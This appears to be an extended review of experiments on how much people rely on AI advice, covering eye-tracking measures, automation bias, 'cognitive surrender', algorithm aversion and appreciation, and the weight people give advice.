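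The rise from 49% to 98% probably overstates what the perfect AI contributed. No comparison group solved the ten main puzzles without an AI, and participants had attempted only one hard puzzle in practice. People with the poor AI reached 75% on hard puzzles, well above both their practice score and the AI's own accuracy. They may have improved with experience. The researchers found no significant learning over the ten puzzles, judging by accuracy before the suggestion appeared, but participants could still have improved between practice and the first main puzzle. The poor suggestions may also have helped, since some participants wrote that they took the orientation of the structure from the AI and chose the colours themselves. If people would have reached 75% without help by then, the perfect AI added about 23 percentage points rather than 49.

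The clearest mistake in reliance was that people relied too little on the slightly flawed AI. On hard puzzles it was right on 97.5% of squares, but participants agreed with it on only 83% and finished with 84% right. Because the AI was wrong on so few squares, they must have rejected at least 14 correct suggestions per 100 squares, while accepting at most 2 or 3 wrong ones. Copying the AI's suggestions would have raised their accuracy by more than 13 points. Cao and Huang note that more trust would have helped, and they suggest that the AI's occasional errors made people cautious when a puzzle was too hard to check. The group had only ten members and their scores varied widely, so a few people may account for much of the loss.

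Cao and colleagues later compared each final answer with the AI's suggestion and with the participant's own work before the suggestion appeared. The final answer was at least as accurate as the better of the two in 93% of puzzles with the perfect AI, 73% with the slightly flawed AI and 68% with the poor one. The comparison is generous to participants' own work because it counts only the squares they had filled in by the halfway point. Someone with four correct squares scored 100%, even if they would have gone wrong on the rest. Some final answers therefore fell short because the puzzles were hard rather than because people used the advice poorly.

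The stakes were low, as the researchers acknowledge, and each person did one session of about 25 minutes. People under pressure, or who have used a system for months, may behave differently. But nothing in the results shows people abandoning a sound judgement of their own for the AI's.

### Later tests of gaze as a sign of reliance

In 2023, Cao and colleagues explored using gaze as a live signal of reliance. They trained statistical models on the 2022 data to predict a participant's final agreement rate from eye movements, time spent, puzzle difficulty and familiarity with AI. They tested the models on nine people whose data they had held back.

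Halfway through a puzzle, the models' predictions were typically off by about 18 percentage points (the square root of the paper's reported mean squared error, 0.031). Shortly before the halfway mark, they were typically off by about 22 points. Most of the improvement came from giving the models one more fact: how closely the participant's unfinished grid already matched the AI's suggestion. That fact had far more weight in the model than any eye movement. The people who ended up agreeing with the AI were mainly those who already agreed with it, and Schemmer and colleagues would not count that as reliance.

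The models also can't distinguish good reliance from bad. Cao and colleagues point out that the models predict how much a person will agree with the AI, but telling whether that agreement is a mistake requires the right answer, which a system in actual use wouldn't have. One remedy they propose is to look for signs of mindless reliance in people's eye movements.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, pursued that idea with a task in which people monitor a scene while an AI raises alarms, as in drone surveillance. They found that the gaze patterns of people verifying an alarm distinguished appropriate reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance. A test with a second group of participants confirmed that the method could detect over-reliance and under-reliance while people worked. Wu and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a good trade-off between deciding quickly and checking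 the alarms, so their model partly measures how carefully people check, which is a more promising target than viewing time alone.

Medical studies suggest the same. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, participants diagnosed cases that came with a correct or incorrect suggested diagnosis. Those who reached the correct diagnosis despite an incorrect suggestion had spent longer on the clinical details that supported the correct one. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of people reading chest X-rays, also measures attention to the evidence, by counting how often readers' eyes move between the AI's output and the image.

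Other researchers have been more cautious about building on the 2022 result. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which discusses Cao and Huang's experiment, tracked doctors' eyes as they received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. It found no correlation between how highly doctors rated an explanation and how often they looked at it. It concludes that researchers need reliable gaze patterns that sort users into types before eye tracking can become central to a system that adapts to its users. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, also does not treat longer viewing as a sign of trust or preference unless other evidence supports that interpretation.

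Gaze can still help to test for over-reliance when researchers combine it with errors and response times. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected images for faults with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Correct advice improved their performance, and wrong advice either harmed it or made no difference. If over-reliance had caused the harm, people should have answered quickly and made particular kinds of error. The researchers did not find that combination and concluded that there was little evidence of over-reliance.

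Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, tested whether eye movements mean the same thing when advice is right and when it is wrong. They asked 54 people to judge 12 claims as true or false from a short supporting text. Each person had no advice on four claims, correct advice from a language model on four, and incorrect advice on four. The researchers matched the two kinds of advice in length and format.

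Advice raised people's confidence whether it was right or wrong. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.22 without advice, 5.93 with correct advice and 5.79 with incorrect advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly (78% without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice). People looked at the supporting text more when the advice was incorrect, which suggests that they went back to the evidence. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the share of time people spent looking at the suggestion hardly depended on its quality. How much people look at the text they use to check advice may be a better sign of reliance than how much they look at the advice itself.

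Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict from eye movements whether a person's decision was right. Most of the models were correct about 79% of the time, which the researchers describe as robust, but a program that always predicted "right" would have done as well, because participants were right about 79% of the time. A better test is how often a model ranks a right decision above a wrong one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Using eye movements alone, the best models trained on all the data did so 62% of the time.

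When the advice was correct, visual attention to it strongly predicted whether the person would decide correctly, but when the advice was incorrect, attention to the supporting text was more predictive. A system would therefore have to determine whether its advice was correct before it could interpret a user's gaze, and if it could do that, it could correct the advice instead.

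## The view that people defer to AI too readily

Cao and Huang's participants mostly kept their own answers when the AI's suggestions were poor. Researchers who think people defer too readily point to other experiments, in which people with access to an AI gave wrong answers they would probably have avoided without it.

People who hold this view argue that we tend to avoid the effort of thinking a problem through when we have an easier option, such as a finished answer from an AI system. As a result, we check the answer too little to catch its mistakes. We may not notice that we have stopped checking, because a quick answer that sounds certain makes us feel more confident in ourselves. People who hold this view accept that AI advice is often good and that people sometimes overrule it, but they object that people follow it almost as readily when it is wrong.

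### From cockpits to chatbots

The worry that people defer to machines too readily is older than chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use automated cockpit systems, and they called the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking "automation bias". This bias leads to errors of omission, such as when a pilot overlooks a falling fuel level because no warning sounded, and errors of commission, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm even though the other instruments look normal.

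*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) draws on two later findings from this research. People scrutinise an automated aid less as they come to trust it, and they make fewer errors of commission when they have to account for their accuracy. If accountability reduces these errors, people must already have been able to catch at least some of them.

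A cockpit alarm covers one kind of event, and the pilot can check it against other instruments. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, fluently and usually with reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that tools like this encourage a broader kind of deference, which they call cognitive surrender.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, start from a theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They distinguish offloading part of the work, as when someone gives a calculator one step of a problem and goes on reasoning, from surrender, which means taking the AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They do not call surrender inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy.

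Three experiments with 1,372 people tested the idea, and the researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

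In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the appealing wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

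The third experiment repeated the test online, with and without rewards. The table shows how often people in both experiments solved the puzzles, including the ones where they ignored the chatbot.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no rewards | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

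People with the chatbot were also more confident. In the first experiment they rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

Participants chose whether to consult the chatbot, so those who asked may have been the ones who would have failed anyway. This is a fair criticism of the 79.8%, which covers only the puzzles on which people asked. It does not explain the fall in accuracy from 46% to 32%, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot and counted every puzzle.

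The 79.8% includes many cases in which people would have given the same wrong answer without help. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points over all puzzles, and people consulted it on 53% of them. If access made no difference on the puzzles where people did not consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where they did. So for every 100 times people asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, and in roughly 27 of those cases they would otherwise have been right. Shaw and Nave do not make this calculation, but the effect it implies is still large. People overruled the wrong answer only about 20 times in 100, so they would have been right alone at most 47 times, and the chatbot led them to a wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

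The researchers did not ask participants for a first answer, and some may have typed the puzzle into the chat window before trying to solve it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stop forming their own judgements than that they overrule them.

Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone and almost the same as the chatbot's own 50%. Following so many wrong answers therefore did not leave them worse off overall. Nave accepts this, saying in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. For him, the key finding is that when the AI is wrong, people both do worse than they would have without it and are more confident.

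### Time pressure, rewards and personal traits

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, participants given 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without a time limit, although the researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely on it more. They also found no reliable sign that time pressure made people less selective about the chatbot's advice. On puzzles without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer from it overruled it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time under time pressure.

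The third experiment had 450 participants. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overruled 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), which suggests that they were checking the advice, not simply distrusting it more.

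Rewards and feedback did not remove the harm, however. The group that received them was 64% accurate on puzzles without the chatbot and 46% accurate when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of 19 points before rounding. The gap in the other group was 12 points, though the rewarded group was better at the puzzles in general. Since the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles and would have seen about three wrong answers, which is little experience to learn from.

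As Shaw points out in the interview, people needed only a little checking to find out whether the chatbot was right about these puzzles, so it is hard to defend them by saying that checking was tedious. But in the first two experiments participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to make even that effort.

In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without it. Across all three experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Each increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, although neither trait predicted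 this in the second experiment alone. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so participants' experience with the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers, while Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people with an AI stop admitting that they don't know. In five experiments, published in July 2026, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the football kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

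The researchers asked about details that few online texts describe, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The AI was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, and participants never saw its name. In the first experiment participants could query it live, but about 10% of requests failed. In the replication and all later experiments, the researchers showed them one of three recorded wrong answers to each question, chosen at random.

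| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b: replication | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2: no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: stakes, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
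| 4: unrequested advice, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: unrequested advice, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and when nothing was at stake they gave about a third as many right answers. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when people had access to the AI and nothing was at stake.

In the conditions with stakes, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for answering "I don't know". The researchers predicted that stakes would make people answer "I don't know" more often, and that access to the AI would weaken this effect. But stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers slightly or not at all, and by a similar amount with and without the AI.

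The stakes had a clearer effect on how people used the advice. When money depended on their answers, people requested advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the second experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third. People with the AI also gave more right answers when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to, since they can still use it when they have a reason.

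In the third experiment, participants who had the AI and money at stake answered about 76% of the questions wrong. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI. The loss was small in absolute terms but large relative to the base payment of £0.30 for taking part, and most of them still deferred to the AI.

In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as a search engine may put an AI summary above its results, and the pattern was the same. Because participants did not choose whether to consult the AI, this result is the best reply to the objection that people who consult an AI differ from people who don't.

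### Was it sensible to follow the advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately had the AI give wrong advice. They argue that when advice is good, following it is sensible, so an experimenter cannot tell efficient use of a tool from a failure to think. If the advice is almost always wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the fall in "I don't know" answers.

The experiment does show that following the advice left participants worse off. But they did not know that the researchers had picked questions this model gets wrong, and delegating can be reasonable given what a person knows, even if it turns out badly. On 9 July 2026 the team put the same questions to newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right by the paper's list of acceptable answers. Participants who copied either model would have scored 83%, about three times what they scored alone.

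The researchers reply that they set out to isolate what people do when an answer is available but unreliable, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They also say nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Critics who think reliance depends on accuracy and effort go further and argue that experiments in which the AI is made to give wrong answers cannot show bias at all.

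For this reason, the fall in "I don't know" answers is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the fall in right answers. A person who has received an answer from a source they consider decent has a reason to stop saying they don't know, but no such reason to give up an answer they do know. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some participants gave up answers they knew, since people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right.

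The scoring makes it hard to say how many did. The researchers accepted "a car" as the vehicle a character drives, and green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone who had never seen the film could score a point by guessing "a car", but would not score by copying the AI's "Fiat 500". So part of the loss comes from people no longer making lucky guesses.

Two of the 18 AI suggestions recorded as wrong, a white football kit and a green turtle, match the list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied every suggestion could have scored up to 11%. Without stakes, participants with the AI scored between 7% and 11%, so as a group they did no better than if they had copied everything.

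The age of the models matters less in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because the researchers set how often GPT-4o was wrong. A stronger model given the same instructions would have made the same number of mistakes, although its justifications might have been more persuasive.

### Advice from machines and advice from people

Neither team asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and neither included a human adviser. The results would look much the same if people deferred to any ready answer, whether it came from an AI or a person. When asked in the interview whether talking to another person would have a similar effect, Nave replied that no human adviser is as easy to consult or available at every hour. That is a reason to expect people to defer to AI more often, but it does not show that they give its advice more weight than a person's.

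*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) comes closer to testing both points, with an experiment whose plan was described in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). Two players are paired, and the first either keeps a sum of money or hands it all to the second. The experimenters triple any money handed over, and the second player then keeps everything or returns half. A first player who hands over $10 therefore ends up with either $15 or nothing, and can judge the second player only by their past choices.

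In one round of the planned game, the first player also receives advice, which the researchers attribute to either an expert or a language model. They compare the player's choice with the player's stated intuition and with the choices of a control group that sees the same history without advice.

In 2024 Klingbeil and colleagues reported that people followed advice simply because they knew it came from an AI, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This is the most direct evidence so far that some people set aside their own judgement because an AI's advice contradicted it.

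It is less clear whether they were wrong to do so. Nobody can know in advance what the other player will do, as the researchers acknowledged in their 2023 plan, so advice that contradicts a player's intuition is not necessarily bad. The researchers reasoned that players who receive advice only once have no experience to suggest that it is better than their own judgement, and should reject it at least when it is most counterintuitive. But many people have used AI systems outside the laboratory and may bring expectations from that experience.

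The extra weight people gave to the AI label may also be fragile. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, used a simplified version of the game in which advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT in half of the decisions and from another participant in the other half. Participants followed both about equally often. The thesis is weak evidence against the earlier result, because it had only 71 participants, almost all of them students, when its own calculation called for at least 104. It also compared the AI with an ordinary participant rather than an expert.

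*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports experiments in which participants answered reasoning questions with two options, discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes and could then change their answers. One experiment compared a language model with human advisers, who were other participants. People went along with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Because each adviser made its own arguments, the gap may reflect how well the model argues as much as any preference for machines.

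Two of these studies suggest that people defer largely because they overestimate the AI. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, but recovered once the researchers told them how good the adviser was. The paper attributes part of the undue reliance to people's expectations of AI. Jones and colleagues found that a model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the right answers, and 21% of the time when they received outcome feedback. They note that such feedback may not be available in many areas of life.

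## The view that people hold to their own judgement

Researchers who think people hold too closely to their own opinion usually use the judge-advisor design, in which participants answer before they see the advice. They find that participants move towards the advice, but less than its accuracy justifies. In most of the experiments behind the view that people defer too readily, participants could see the AI's answer before they had worked out their own.

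### Discounting advice from anyone

In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, and receive another person's estimate as advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave the other person's estimate less weight than their own, and called this egocentric discounting. The result is common. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which found that on average people give advice substantially less than equal weight.

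Equal weight is the natural standard when neither person knows more than the other. If their errors are independent and usually about the same size, averaging the two estimates halves the expected squared error (the miss multiplied by itself, so that large misses count for more). If the adviser's squared error is r times the person's, and the person gives the advice a weight of w, the share of the person's original error that remains is:

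(1 − w)² + r × w²

The table compares the best possible weight with 0.3, roughly the weight people gave to other people's estimates in two of the experiments below.

| Adviser's squared error | Best weight | Error left at the best weight | Error left at a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 0.50 | 50% | 58% |
| Half the person's | 0.67 | 33% | 54% |
| A tenth of the person's | 0.91 | 9% | 50% |

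Someone who moves 30% of the way towards the advice of an equally good adviser gets most of the available benefit. If the adviser is much better, moving 30% of the way leaves half of the error, when following the advice more closely could have removed almost all of it. People therefore lose more accuracy by discounting advice as AI systems become more accurate than their users. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in *Communications Psychology* that found people still don't use AI advice as much as they could.

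Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Other psychologists think people overrate their own ability, or that they anchor on their first number and adjust too little from it. If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right, explaining the advice should make people follow it more. If people overrate themselves, those with the most inflated opinion of their skill should discount advice the most. If anchoring were the only cause, people would discount a machine's advice as much as a person's.

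### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. In some of the experiments, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do, and a statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants first saw how the model had performed, how a human forecaster had performed, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. In most of the experiments, the human forecaster was the participant.

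People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Choosing the human over the model cost participants bonus money, because the model was the better forecaster.

The experiments on "algorithm aversion" do not show a general dislike of algorithms, because people who had not seen the model perform were more willing to choose it than people who had. Participants had to commit to one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, whereas a person with an AI assistant can usually accept one suggestion and reject the next. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust the model's forecasts. Many more people chose to use the model, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly,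 and their forecasts improved as a result. Part of the aversion therefore seems to be a reluctance to give up the final say.

These results also suggest that outcome feedback doesn't always help people decide when to rely on advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback protected people from an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer. But in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, it turned people against an adviser that forecast better than they did, because they saw the errors that even a good forecaster makes.

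### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw a second estimate. Everyone saw the same number, but the researchers told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label.

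People therefore preferred the algorithm to other people as a source of advice. But the weight they gave its advice was below 0.5, so on average they still relied slightly more on their own estimate.

Logg and colleagues also had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or a stranger's. Fewer people chose the algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate, although a majority still did. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

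Aversion and appreciation can both be real because the experiments differ in what participants know and what they are asked to do. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they were estimating quantities with a definite answer. Castelo and colleagues (2019), cited by Fu and Hanaki, found that people are more averse to algorithms in tasks that seem subjective than in those that seem objective.

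### Advice from ChatGPT, students and linguists

Fu and Hanaki tested a language model as the adviser. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written some of the articles entirely and the second part of others. Students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. In 2023 and 2024, 45 students saw estimates from GPT-4 and 42 saw estimates from other students in the room. In 2025, the researchers ran the experiment with 133 more students and added advice from linguists at three Japanese universities.

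Accuracy in the table is 100 minus the average distance from the right answer, in percentage points. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 60.3.

| Adviser | Sessions | Weight of advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–2024 | 0.592 | 72.1 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–2024 | 0.326 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 0.505 | 72.2 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.322 | 71.6 |
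| Linguists | 2025 | 0.551 | 69.2 |

Students discounted each other's advice heavily, although their peers were about as accurate as they were. They did not discount GPT-4's advice, and in the first sessions they moved 59% of the way to its estimate, giving it more weight than their own. This is the clearest exception to the view that people hold to their own judgement. It also means that anchoring can't fully explain the discounting, because an anchor should have held students back equally whoever gave the advice.

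GPT-4's advice was only a fraction of a point more accurate than the students', so accuracy can't explain much of the gap in weight. Students' beliefs about the source probably mattered more. Students gave advice more weight if they thought its type of source (AI or human) was better at the task. In the 2025 sessions, the linguists' advice received more weight than GPT-4's, although it was less accurate. Fu and Hanaki treat this comparison with caution because they paid the students for accuracy but not the linguists.

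The weight students gave GPT-4 fell from 0.592 to 0.505 between the two sets of sessions, even though the 2025 students used ChatGPT more often in daily life. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed. They can't be sure, because in 2025 they also moved a questionnaire about those beliefs from the end of the experiment to the beginning.

Students were more likely to use advice at all when it was far from their own estimate. But when they did use distant advice, they moved a smaller share of the way towards it. Accuracy rose modestly, from 70.3 to 73.4 for students with GPT-4 and from 71.3 to 72.7 for students with advice from others in the room.

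### Rejecting right advice and following wrong advice

People can reject too much good advice and still follow too much bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured both in a November 2026 experiment. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, judged from photographs and specifications whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable or too high. Then 240 adults who had bought or evaluated used cars each judged 16 listings with GPT-5.1's verdict on the screen. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that GPT-5.1 was right on 75% of them.

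| Out of 100 decisions | Participant followed the advice | Participant overrode the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 right | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 wrong | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |
| Total | 69.5 | 30.5 | 100 |

Participants rejected about 28% of GPT-5.1's right verdicts (20.8 of 75) and about 39% of its wrong ones (9.7 of 25), so they were somewhat better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. But because right verdicts were three times as common, more than two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes. They got 63.9% of decisions right and would have got 75% right by copying GPT-5.1 every time.

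By that score they relied on the AI too little, but they also followed 61% of its wrong verdicts. The two measures of reliance conflict here, as they do in the experiments that Guo and colleagues examined.

Many participants probably made both kinds of error. The totals cover the whole group, so they can't rule out a sharp split between people who followed everything and people who rejected a great deal, but such a split would have spread the scores more widely. The standard deviation of participants' scores was 11.5 percentage points. With 16 decisions each, about 12 would be expected if everyone had the same underlying chance of being right.

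The experiment is limited evidence that people cling to their own opinion. Participants saw the verdict together with the car, so nobody knows what they would have answered alone. They also received a fixed payment however well they did, which gave them little reason to take care.

The researchers also tested whether people follow advice more when they see the reasons for it, as Yaniv and Kleinberger's account predicts. When GPT-5.1 was right, participants followed it 74.6% of the time with a written explanation and 69.9% without one. Explanations did not help participants catch its errors.

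The researchers also showed some participants two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications, and this had a stronger effect. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who could see them followed right advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who could not, and rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. The agreement was not evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had arranged for GPT-5.1 to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

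People discounted the AI's verdicts less when they saw more support for them, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. This raised their scores because GPT-5.1 was usually right. The same change would have lowered their scores with a weaker system.

### Overrating one's own skill

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who felt confident in their own knowledge were less inclined to use AI advice, even from a demonstrably reliable system. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) asked whether such confidence was misplaced.

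He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered each question, saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right on four of every six questions. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers compared this estimate with the actual score.

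| First six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer much less often and corrected far fewer of their own mistakes. If they had copied the AI's advice every time, they would have scored 67%, which is 22 percentage points higher than their actual score.

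He and colleagues read this as evidence that an inflated view of one's own skill leads to under-reliance. But the way they grouped participants could produce part of the gap by itself. Suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right. One follows good advice and does get four right, so the guess counts as accurate. The other ignores the same advice and gets two right, so the guess counts as an overestimate. Both had the same opinion of themselves, but the second is placed in the overestimating group because they ignored the advice, which is the behaviour the grouping is supposed to explain.

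He and colleagues ran a better test by changing people's opinion of themselves. Between two sets of six questions, about half of the participants worked through four tutorial questions that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Their estimates of their own scores became more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then corrected 36% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, up from 24%, but the improvement did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Their switch rate rose only slightly, from 31% to 36%.

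After the tutorial, the accuracy of people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI. A simpler possibility is that the researchers had picked out people with unusually good or bad scores on six questions, and such scores tend to move back towards the average on the next six, even without a tutorial. They found no significant difference in reliance or accuracy between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not. The study therefore shows that overestimating oneself is correlated with rejecting good advice, but not how far one causes the other.

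### Preferring a human adviser without following one more

Many people say they would rather have advice from a human, but that preference need not affect how much they use AI advice once they have it. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, tested this in investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, participants first said whether they wanted advice from a person or an AI. They made an investment decision with real money at stake, then received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could revise their decision.

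Most participants disliked AI and preferred human advisers, but AI and human recommendations influenced them equally. Musso and Kappes (2023) described what appears to be an early stage of the same project, in which 138 people made investments over 32 rounds and another 578 over 26 rounds. Over that many rounds, people can learn from an adviser's record, so their initial preference may matter less.

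Differences in what the experiments measured help to explain why aversion appears in some and not in others. Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose, while the investment experiments measured how people used advice from an adviser they had not chosen. Someone may avoid an AI adviser when there is an alternative and still take its advice when there isn't. Equal influence also doesn't mean strong influence, because people may have discounted both kinds of advice.

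People can also rate AI advice above human advice without relying on it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. This fits the view that people hold to their own judgement, at least in a decision about their own values. However, the comparison could miss some influence if advisers persuaded some people to give more and others to give less.

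Other evidence suggests that chatbots can change people's choices more than human advisers do. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid by the researchers to promote a fund were significantly less effective. Unlike a donation, the choice of fund had a right answer, but many participants may have been unsure what it was and so had little opinion of their own to defend.

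### Keeping an answer but doubting it

A person who rejects advice may still be affected by it. Soleimanof and Neufeld, of Ivey Business School in Canada, examined this in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. According to *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026), pairs of participants had a short conversation, and each person decided how much money to give the other. Each then predicted how much the other had given, rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction. No AI had analysed the conversation, and the researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's own prediction so that the two always conflicted.

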